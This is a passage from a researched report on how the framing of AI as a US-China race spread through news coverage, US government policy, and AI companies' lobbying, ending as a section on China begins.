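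The archive they searched also lacks The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. Xie and Jiang's *Digital technology races between China and the US* (2025) suggests what the Journal might have added. They coded 2,106 articles about Chinese digital technology, including AI, 5G and cloud computing, from the Journal and The New York Times. The Journal leaned more towards competition, while the Times leaned more towards threat and confrontation. In the competition articles, the Journal focused more on companies competing for markets, while the Times focused more on rivalry over the technology itself. Including the Journal in CSET's collection might therefore have added mostly business stories to the count.

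Every article in Xie and Jiang's sample was about China, so their results cannot show what share of AI news uses the race framing. In *A 'New Arms Race'?*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) compared The Washington Post with Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, but they also focused more on how newspapers portray the contest than on how common the race framing is.

### Did the framing start with specialists?

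Imbrie and colleagues noticed that after 2015 the competition frame declined in the specialist outlets covered by the first study, but not in their wider collection. They suggested that foreign policy writers hardened their language between 2012 and 2015, and that this may have encouraged general audiences to see AI as a competition.

The data fit this suggestion, but they also fit other explanations. If the framing took time to pass from specialists to everyone else, its share should have peaked later in the wider collection. It peaked in 2015 in both, although yearly figures would hide a delay of a few months. The two collections also don't cleanly separate specialist from general outlets. Reuters, one of the three outlets in the first study, is a general news agency, while the wider collection is full of press releases and investment news. A shared event could also explain the timing,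 since the 2015 open letter warning of an arms race in AI weapons gave specialist and general journalists a reason to use the phrase at the same time.

The related phrase "AI cold war" may have spread by another route. It goes back to an October 2018 article in Wired, which pointed to an essay on the dangers of AI that Henry Kissinger had written for The Atlantic. Kissinger was a foreign policy specialist, but both magazines are for general readers, so specialists can evidently reach the public without going through the specialist press. The phrase also narrows the subject to two countries. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) argues that the phrase may misrepresent how AI capabilities are distributed around the world, and calls for more research on other countries' strategies.

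### The rise and fall of killer robots

The killer robots frame was almost as common as the competition frame in 2015, but by 2020 it was the least common of the four. Imbrie and colleagues note that its peak coincided with a busy period for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons. They think a smaller rise in 2017 could be related to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that went viral after its first showing at a United Nations weapons meeting. Their only evidence is the timing, but it suggests the coverage depended on campaigners giving journalists something to report.

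The competition frame's share of AI coverage fell after 2015 along with that of killer robots, then levelled off, so we can't conclude that the race framing pushed killer robots out of the news. AI coverage was growing quickly, and most of the new articles used none of the four frames, so both lost share to ordinary reporting on companies and products. The ranking of the frames is less reliable than the trends because the search counted killer robot phrases such as "human control" or "existential risk" anywhere in an article that mentioned AI, but counted competition words only when they were right next to the mention of AI.

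Some of the vocabulary survived in other debates. Anthis and colleagues grouped words from 371,312 newspaper articles published from 2018 to mid-2024 into topics. One topic combined "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop" with "doomsday", and the researchers labelled it as campaigns about existential risk. On Twitter, killer robots remained a separate topic.

### After ChatGPT

No one seems to have published a count of how often the race framing has appeared in the news since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is a large gap because AI coverage has grown so much since then. Ryazanov and colleagues' sample averaged 132 articles a month in the six months before the release and 842 a month in the six months after. Even if the race framing's share had stayed the same, the number of articles containing it would have increased more than sixfold.

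Ryazanov and colleagues instead measured language about danger. The share of articles containing it rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two annotators read 400 sentences with such language, half from before the release and half from after. They judged that AI was presented as the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. The growth came mostly from mentions of specific misuses, such as fraud, and of unspecified threats. Fear of AI itself was therefore becoming more common, regardless of any change in fear of losing a race.

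Piper and Pearman found that the lessons of North American AI stories from January 2022 to September 2024 put less emphasis on competitiveness and cooperation than those of stories from China, India and the Middle East, and more on risk, greed and bias. This suggests that American news did not mainly present AI as a race to win, since competitiveness would probably stand out if it had. But the evidence is weak, because the competitiveness may be that of a company, and a story about China catching up can end with a warning.

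Some elements of the race framing are easier to find. Anthis and colleagues identified a newspaper topic called "China Rising", whose typical words include "geopolitical" and "tightening". This shows that newspapers wrote about AI in the context of tensions with China, but not that they described a race. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from 2020 to 2023. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate impacts. These comparisons conveyed fear of AI rather than of a rival country, so searching for nuclear language would be a poor way to count the race framing.

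### Anti-Chinese themes in American coverage

*Yellow Techno-Peril* examines the content of news stories about the AI race. Its author used daily Google alerts in 2022 and 2023 for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US AI competition", then closely read the relevant articles, which came mainly from American media.

The first theme was a clash of civilisations. Articles presented China and the United States as so culturally different that cooperation seemed hopeless. The second was techno-Orientalism, a habit of imagining Asian people as technologically advanced but devious or less than human. The paper traces this habit at least as far back as the American panic over Japanese industry in the 1980s, and warns that such fears can make Chinese Americans look like agents of a foreign government. It cites the 1982 murder of Vincent Chin and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme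 that looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions between 2018 and 2022.

Close reading can show that these themes exist, but not how common they are. The alerts selected for articles about the AI race, and *Yellow Techno-Peril* does not estimate how many of those had racial overtones. Some readers will also object that criticism of the Chinese government is not hostility to Chinese people. Comparing this coverage with coverage of a rival such as Russia would help separate the two.

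### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 drew about 70,000 media mentions worldwide in a few days, according to Bulldog Reporter, a public relations trade site. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite launch of 1957 that set off the space race. Much of the media also saw the story in geopolitical terms, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI* (2025) urged readers to look critically at such metaphors. Writers had already described a Google program's victory over the world's best Go player in 2017 as China's Sputnik moment. Scholars at the University of Michigan also saw techno-Orientalism in the reaction to DeepSeek.

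So the race framing was probably unusually prominent that week, but nobody seems to have measured its share of coverage. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a study of the themes and framing of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, may be a source for such a count. For the period since then, the evidence is journalists' impressions. In May 2026, Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reported that China was becoming an "all-purpose bogeyman" in American arguments against slowing down AI.

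Imbrie and colleagues published their search patterns, so anyone with access to the same archive could extend their figures to 2026. Separating countries from companies and checking a larger sample by hand would improve on the original count.

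## How did the race framing take hold in the US government?

Government records show who influenced whom better than news counts do, because they have dates, footnotes and known authors. The American record starts in 2017, when a Chinese plan alarmed defence specialists. By 2025, the US government's AI strategy opened with the race framing. Officials named China as the rival throughout, but they used the framing to justify very different, sometimes directly opposite, policies.

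### How Washington read China's 2017 plan

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, also starts its timeline of race rhetoric in 2017.

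American defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote that the country was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and that the contest might matter more than the space race. By 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was citing China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI.

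These look like separate reactions to one event. Anyone who read the plan could see, without Booz Allen's help, that China meant to compete. But readers did not have to conclude that this was a race with one winner. In 2025 the European Commission also committed itself to becoming a global leader in AI, and this does not seem to have caused similar alarm in Washington. American readers supplied some of the race framing themselves, probably because they were already worried about China's growing power.

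### A commission and its successor

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In their 2021 final report, the commissioners wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They recommended more federal money for AI research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

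The commissioners also considered the concentration of AI in a few large companies a threat to American competitiveness, an argument that people who cite the race often leave out. They reasoned that those companies were drawing talent away from government and start-ups, and that few start-ups could afford the computing power to compete. Officials planning a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data and computing for researchers, cited the commission's report and promised to "democratize" AI, which is clear evidence that the commission's ideas reached them. But AI Now objects that the government would have to rent much of the computing from the same large companies, so the commission's worry about concentration had little effect on the design.

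The commission closed on 1 October 2021. That same month its leaders, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari, founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a privately funded organisation with the same stated goals. They modelled it on a Rockefeller study project from 1956, early in the Cold War. Within a year SCSP warned that the United States was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" the contest. AI Now treats this succession as a prime example of how a talking point became an institution, which seems right, since SCSP gave the temporary commission's argument a permanent staff.

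The budget evidence is weaker. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. (The $5 billion estimate for 2020 that Scharre used must have counted more kinds of spending.) The request more than doubled but fell well short of the fivefold increase the commissioners wanted, and the Pentagon might have asked for more money anyway as the technology improved.

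By 2021 technology lobbyists were telling Congress that antitrust bills would weaken American companies against China. President Biden took the opposite view in an order on competition he signed that July. He argued that the right response to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of domestic monopolies.

### The chip controls of October 2022

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment used to make them. These controls turned the race framing into a policy of slowing China's progress in AI.

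The evidence of transmission is stronger here than anywhere else in this history. According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, the key work on the policy came from several people who had overlapped at the White House science office and at CSET, the Georgetown centre that counted race language in the news. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the NSCAI. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. The policy also resembled the NSCAI's recommendation on chipmaking equipment from the year before.

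But CSET's researchers had written critically about race language, and a person could favour the chip controls without adopting it, simply to keep certain chips out of Chinese weapons. The Commerce Department largely explained the rules that way in public. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made a broader case at a summit organised by SCSP in September 2022. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

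Neither explanation depended on AGI. Transformer reports that officials also privately worried that whichever country reached AGI first would gain permanent dominance. This is plausible given Matheny's background, but the evidence for it in 2022 is thin. By Transformer's own account, key officials became much more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT came out, when the first controls were already in force. Its most direct evidence of private thinking is a January 2025 Axios report that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China". The race to AGI may therefore have been more a reason to keep and tighten the controls than to introduce them.

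The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with other critics of the race framing, so it is not a detached account. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported CSET, the think tank RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Ideas about AI reached the government through junior staff such as these fellows as well as through famous advisers, although a fellow's presence in an office does not show what the fellow argued for.

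### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Before 2024, most official texts were about leadership in AI generally. That year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the government to pursue a single technology, AGI. Its annual report, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The recommendation came five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, which makes a similar case, but the timing is poor evidence that the commissioners got the idea from him. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, is the obvious comparison for any crash programme, and it was already in use long before 2024. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI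 Manhattan Project". A citation, a draft or a commissioner's recollection would be better evidence of Aschenbrenner's influence than the phrase.

The recommendation was not binding, and it did not persuade the next administration. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under President Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration still treated AI as a race, but with a goal other than AGI.

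### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. He also warned that without safeguards, AI could create new threats. On 20 January, Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks then said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

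Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1 cannot have been the reason. Sacks used the race to defend a decision Trump had already made. Researchers who found race language increasing alongside deregulation could easily reverse cause and effect in a case like this.

Marc Andreessen's "Sputnik moment" gave politicians a convenient phrase, but the comparison is so familiar in American politics that a member of Congress who used it that week may not have taken it from him.

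Congress then built the framing into its hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several examples. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, titled a May 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, told the same hearing that her side wanted to win against China too. At a House hearing, Representative Gary Palmer said that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". A hearing's title influences what witnesses talk about. Witnesses at a hearing about how to win a race will find it awkward to question whether the race exists, and much easier to argue that their preferred policy would help win it.

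Critics of the race framing also reached Congress. The record of a House hearing on 2 April 2025 includes an essay by the AI Now Institute (2025) arguing that industry was cynically using the race to resist antitrust law, though an essay in a hearing record has far less influence than a hearing's title.

### The AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed officials to write an action plan. When the government asked for comments, Google's submission in March welcomed that goal and quoted the phrase word for word. In this case the wording clearly passed from the government to a company. That does not show that the government started the argument, since companies had been warning officials about China for years.

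The plan, titled *Winning the Race*, appeared in July 2025. Its first line says that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Officials could now assume the race without having to defend the idea, and go straight to the policies they wanted. These included fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, fewer state AI laws and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon.

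The meaning of "winning" had also changed. For Biden's officials, it mostly meant keeping advanced chips away from China. For Sacks, it meant that the world would run on American technology, and he argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. So two administrations used the same framing to defend opposite positions on chip exports. The framing made AI policy a matter of beating China, but how officials tried to do that depended on whether they expected AGI soon and on whom they listened to.

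### Does the race framing prevent regulation?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the race framing has become one of the main political arguments against regulating AI. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea behind it, that a country should give up safety rules now, win the race, and then set rules from a position of strength. If every country reasons this way, all become less safe, a result he calls mutually assured deregulation.

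The sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, if regulation slows developers substantially, and if the extra speed does more for security than oversight would. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can encourage investment, and that unregulated AI would help hostile states carry out cyberattacks and help small groups make biological weapons.

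The shrinking gap will not persuade anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of months could be decisive. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. Those findings may not carry over to AI, where a three-month delay can erase most of a company's lead.

Abiri's evidence that the race framing actually stops regulation is mainly a large collection of quotations from Cruz, Trump and Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The quotations show that politicians give the race as a reason for not regulating, but not that they would regulate without it. Congress has struggled for years to pass even narrow rules for technology companies. The race argument also does not always succeed. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters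 warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban did not become law.

Some politicians have used the race framing to argue for regulation. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a framework for regulating AI and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could otherwise "set the rules of the game". He said innovation had to be the "north star". This is a mild case of absorption, because safety rules had to be justified as a way of staying ahead.

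### The order that Trump postponed

A better test came in May 2026, when the White House withdrew a finished order on AI oversight at the last minute. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), most of the order directed government agencies to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. One section would have created a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models, so that officials could find security problems before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

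On 21 May, the White House called off the signing ceremony for an AI security order about three hours before it was due to start. Some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

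Trump gave the race as his reason in public, but what happened in private is less certain. Unnamed officials said that Sacks, who had already left his White House post, telephoned Trump that morning, within hours of the decision, and passed on fears that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. But another source said that Trump "just hates regulation", so the race may have been a respectable explanation for something he wanted to do anyway.

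Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The government would get a model for up to 30 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, down from 90 in the draft, and the commerce secretary gained a role in consultations. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days.

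The intervention had a modest visible effect, delaying the order by 12 days and shortening the review period by two-thirds. But the draft's measures were already voluntary, and the race framing may have had more influence earlier, by persuading officials not to propose anything mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that voluntary measures had become the most this administration would accept. The administration's supporters were less united. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had asked him to require testing of advanced models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed.

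The final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) mentions "global AI dominance" but not "race" or "China". A keyword search for the race framing would probably miss it, although Trump had delayed it because of the race.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

In a CNBC interview in July 2026, Trump said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race". He accepted the need for some guard rails but wanted "as little as possible", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). By September he had shortened the framing to a slogan, "whoever wins AI wins". The slogan doesn't define winning, so it fits a race to AGI, a contest for customers or an arms race equally well.

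On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump responded the next day by blaming such warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and saying that winning would help deal with the risks. His response absorbed the safety argument into the race framing by treating safety as a benefit of winning.

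Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, also wanted safety measures but warned against losing America's edge to China. He said he had discussed AI with Trump, so he may have got the argument from him, although Republicans had been making it for years. The spread of the rival message is easier to trace here. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for slower development and openly cited the chief executives as his authority.

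Later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By early December, "Lead the World in SI" topped the list of priorities on the White House website. The White House had probably just replaced "AI" with "SI" in its existing goal of leading the world, though a reader who didn't know about the agreement might think the government had officially joined a race to superintelligence.

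## What have AI companies said about the race, and what did it win them?

AI companies were citing a race with China in Washington years before the government built its AI strategy around one. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how companies invoked the race from 2017 to 2025. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on the paper, lists testimony, advertisements and submissions to government alongside the policies, contracts and appointments that accompanied them. Liu concludes that companies used the race to promote a wide range of policies, including chip controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. This method shows what a company asked for and when, but not what officials would have done if nobody had asked.

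### A sales pitch and a Senate hearing

The earliest example dates from 2017, when Sam Altman began telling American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* (Landymore), which summarises a New Yorker investigation, reports that when officials asked Altman for his source, he replied, "I've heard things". One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. The pitch does not seem to have worked, and much of OpenAI's money came instead from Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion.

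The same investigation describes a more extreme idea from 2017. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, had suggested an international body to prevent an arms race. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, reportedly proposed playing governments such as China's and Russia's against each other, perhaps in a bidding war for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would have to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. The company dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. If the former employees are right, some of OpenAI's leaders considered starting a race to profit from it.

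Mark Zuckerberg's early argument about competition with China was milder. In April 2018 he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him what sort of regulation would not help. Zuckerberg accepted that companies should get special consent for face recognition, but said Americans still had to be able to innovate "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

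The Chinese competitors were real. VentureBeat noted that SenseTime, a face recognition company, had raised $600 million only days earlier. Facebook also had a real interest in the technology, since it had reportedly just delayed a home device with face recognition because of privacy concerns. But the scandal that had brought Zuckerberg to the Senate had nothing to do with China, and two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

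### Selling AI to the military

Defence companies used the race to argue for buying their products. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". It linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

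The Pentagon gave Scale a $249 million deal in 2022 and Palantir contracts worth up to $10 billion. However, Scale's deal came more than two years before the advertisement, and the Pentagon may have bought these products because they were useful. Scale also had other ways to reach the government, since Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior technology officials, used to be a managing director there.

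### One reason for every request

When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent 15 pages that mention China more than 30 times. The company made five groups of proposals and gave competition with China as a reason for each.

| What OpenAI wanted | How China came into it | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from state rules on the most advanced models, for companies that cooperate with federal officials | State laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones | The plan discouraged state AI laws |
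| Strict chip controls on China, and a revised version of Biden's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers | The world should build on American AI, not Chinese | The plan promoted exports of American AI, but officials had already said they would scrap the rule |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same work anyway | The plan did not address copyright |
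| Faster permits, tax credits and loans for data centres and power | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by China | The plan called for faster construction |
| Quicker government purchases of AI | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its administration and army | The plan called for more government purchases |

OpenAI gained the least from its most dramatic warning. It wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and Americans lost the right to train on copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over", but the plan did not address copyright.

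The other matches are poor evidence of influence. The White House received 8,755 comments, according to Mintz (2025), and many companies wanted fewer rules and more data centres. Abiri notes that Google also told the government that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global AI competition. The administration already favoured much of what the companies wanted, and OpenAI opened its submission by quoting Trump's order on AI dominance.

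A researcher could test for influence by looking for proposals that only OpenAI made, such as its "National Transmission Highway Act" for power lines and pipelines. A notice in the company's document lets the government reuse the contents without attribution, so a missing citation would not show that officials had ignored the document.

OpenAI kept citing China after the plan came out. In a submission that October, OpenAI (2025) argued for building more American power stations, pointing out that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51.

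### Opposite policies on chips

Anthropic and Nvidia both want America to lead in AI, but they draw opposite conclusions about selling chips to China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the fullest case for restricting sales in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. American companies would certainly have enough chips. If China did too, both countries would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more of it to military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead alone, at least for a while, and might make that lead last by using AI to build better AI.

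Amodei therefore thought well-enforced export controls were the most important factor in which of these worlds came about. He thought smugglers could move tens of thousands of chips, but not millions. DeepSeek's success did not change his mind, because the company reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which left it not much worse equipped than its American rivals. He also wrote that he wanted China to share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and that controls were not a way to "duck the competition". The controls would still hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

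Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". This fits David Sacks's test for winning, which is how much of the world runs on American technology. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* similarly argues that poorly communicated export controls have led some countries to push out American companies, which gives China an opening.

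The administration moved towards Nvidia's position. In January 2026, as Trump was easing the ban so that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, Amodei said the decision was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

Part of the disagreement is about the controls' effects. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, but that Chinese developers adapted with software and models that need less computing power. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

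Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, disputes this. It cites a forecast that Huawei's chips would provide only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and notes that China was investing heavily in chipmaking before the controls began. Those figures are good evidence that China is short of chips. But Anthropic also wrote that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in model intelligence, and cited estimates that the American lead was at least several months. It attributes China's ability to keep up partly to talented researchers, but also to loopholes in the controls and to distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs. Loopholes may well be part of the reason, but this explanation makes the policy hard to test, since a wide gap would show that the controls worked and a narrow one would show that they needed tightening.

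The two companies also seem to have different contests in mind. If AGI is a year or two away, it hardly matters whether China has a strong chip industry in 2035, but Nvidia's share of the Chinese market matters much more if the contest is over adoption and will last for decades. Anthropic now says in a paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, though it also calls the contest for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute" in the same paper.

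Zuckerberg's position combines parts of both. In his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that even a two-month advantage is extremely valuable and that delaying American models by a month could risk the country's lead. He wanted to keep the chip controls, speed up construction and loosen the rules on training data. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models, although they would have been an obvious way to hurt Chinese rivals. He accepted that taking longer to deal with new risks may be safer when American companies are more than a few months ahead.

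Zuckerberg also disagreed with Anthropic about distillation. Anthropic wants the government to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, while he argued that America could not lead if it restricted learning from other models. A law could in principle satisfy both by stopping only Chinese companies. Each position also suits the company's business, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Zuckerberg said that Meta would soon release open ones again.

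The race framing gives companies a common test for any policy, which is whether it helps America stay ahead. Most companies can find a reason why their preferred policy passes, so the framing doesn't settle whether a government should sell chips to China. It would also be hard to infer which policies a company supports from how often it mentions the race. The test still limits the debate, because it makes other concerns, such as privacy or authors' rights, seem less important than a policy's effect on the race with China.

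### Fighting state laws

Companies have invoked the race most consistently to argue against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their representatives. Marc Andreessen, a founder of the firm, had made the same argument at length in an essay against AI safety regulation.

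Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said he objected to it because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The campaign got the veto it wanted, but the governor gave a different reason for it.

Witnesses in Congress also used China as an example of how not to regulate. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme in the testimony. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, agreed that something had to be done but cautioned senators against adopting regulations like China's. This argument is in tension with the one about falling behind, because American rules are less likely to give China the lead if China also regulates AI heavily.

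In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race. Its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

The industry then took the same message into election campaigns. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs of its own, one for AI policy in California and one for candidates in state elections.

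In May 2026 WIRED reported that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, was secretly funding messages that promoted AI and stoked fears about China. This funding shows that donors thought the message would work, but it isn't evidence that the message changed any votes.

### Do the companies believe it?

Most of these speakers stood to gain if Washington believed them. In an earlier work that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that many prominent promoters of the race benefit from it through investments, looser regulation or political influence, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

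A commercial interest in a claim does not make it false. Altman's Manhattan Project story is doubtful because officials looked for evidence and found none, not because he wanted money. Amodei and Nvidia both have commercial reasons for their opposing views on chip controls, and at least one of them must be largely right about whether the controls help America.

Some speakers also seem sincere. NonZero Newsletter, which is critical of both men, describes Amodei's hostility to China as more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's. This is one writer's impression, but other evidence supports it. Amodei's case for chip controls depends on the idea that more computing power reliably produces better AI, which he helped to document at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. He attacked the H200 sales about two months after Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $10 billion in his company.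 Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, which reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, gives him a reason to promote the race to AGI, but someone who believed the forecast would also bet on it. People who think AGI will decide the future are more likely to found or join companies that build it, so the belief may often come before the financial interest.

It is harder to establish what the companies gained from the framing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu that in Washington people can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. That is an exaggeration, because OpenAI did not get its way on copyright and the ten-year ban on state AI laws never took effect.

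Companies with access to officials may not have needed the race argument. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. A researcher could separate the effect of the argument from the effect of access by comparing how often the same company's requests succeed when they mention China and when they don't. OpenAI's submission can't be used for this comparison because it tied every request to China.

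The critics have connections of their own. Hashim, who co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, edits Transformer. The magazine's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also supports the journalism centre where Liu works. As Transformer discloses, the foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's founder joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. One foundation has therefore supported both institutions linked to the chip controls, such as CSET, and writers who criticise the story behind those controls, so it is difficult to predict anyone's position in this debate from their funding.

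Chinese state media have an interest too. In June 2026, People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* retold WIRED's investigation as evidence that Americans were hyping a Chinese AI threat.

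## Has the race framing spread in China?

Whether the race framing has spread in China depends on which version is meant and who is speaking. Chinese state media describe AI as a contest with the United States, and several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but the government's plans are mostly about getting the rest of the economy to use AI.

### One chip, four readings

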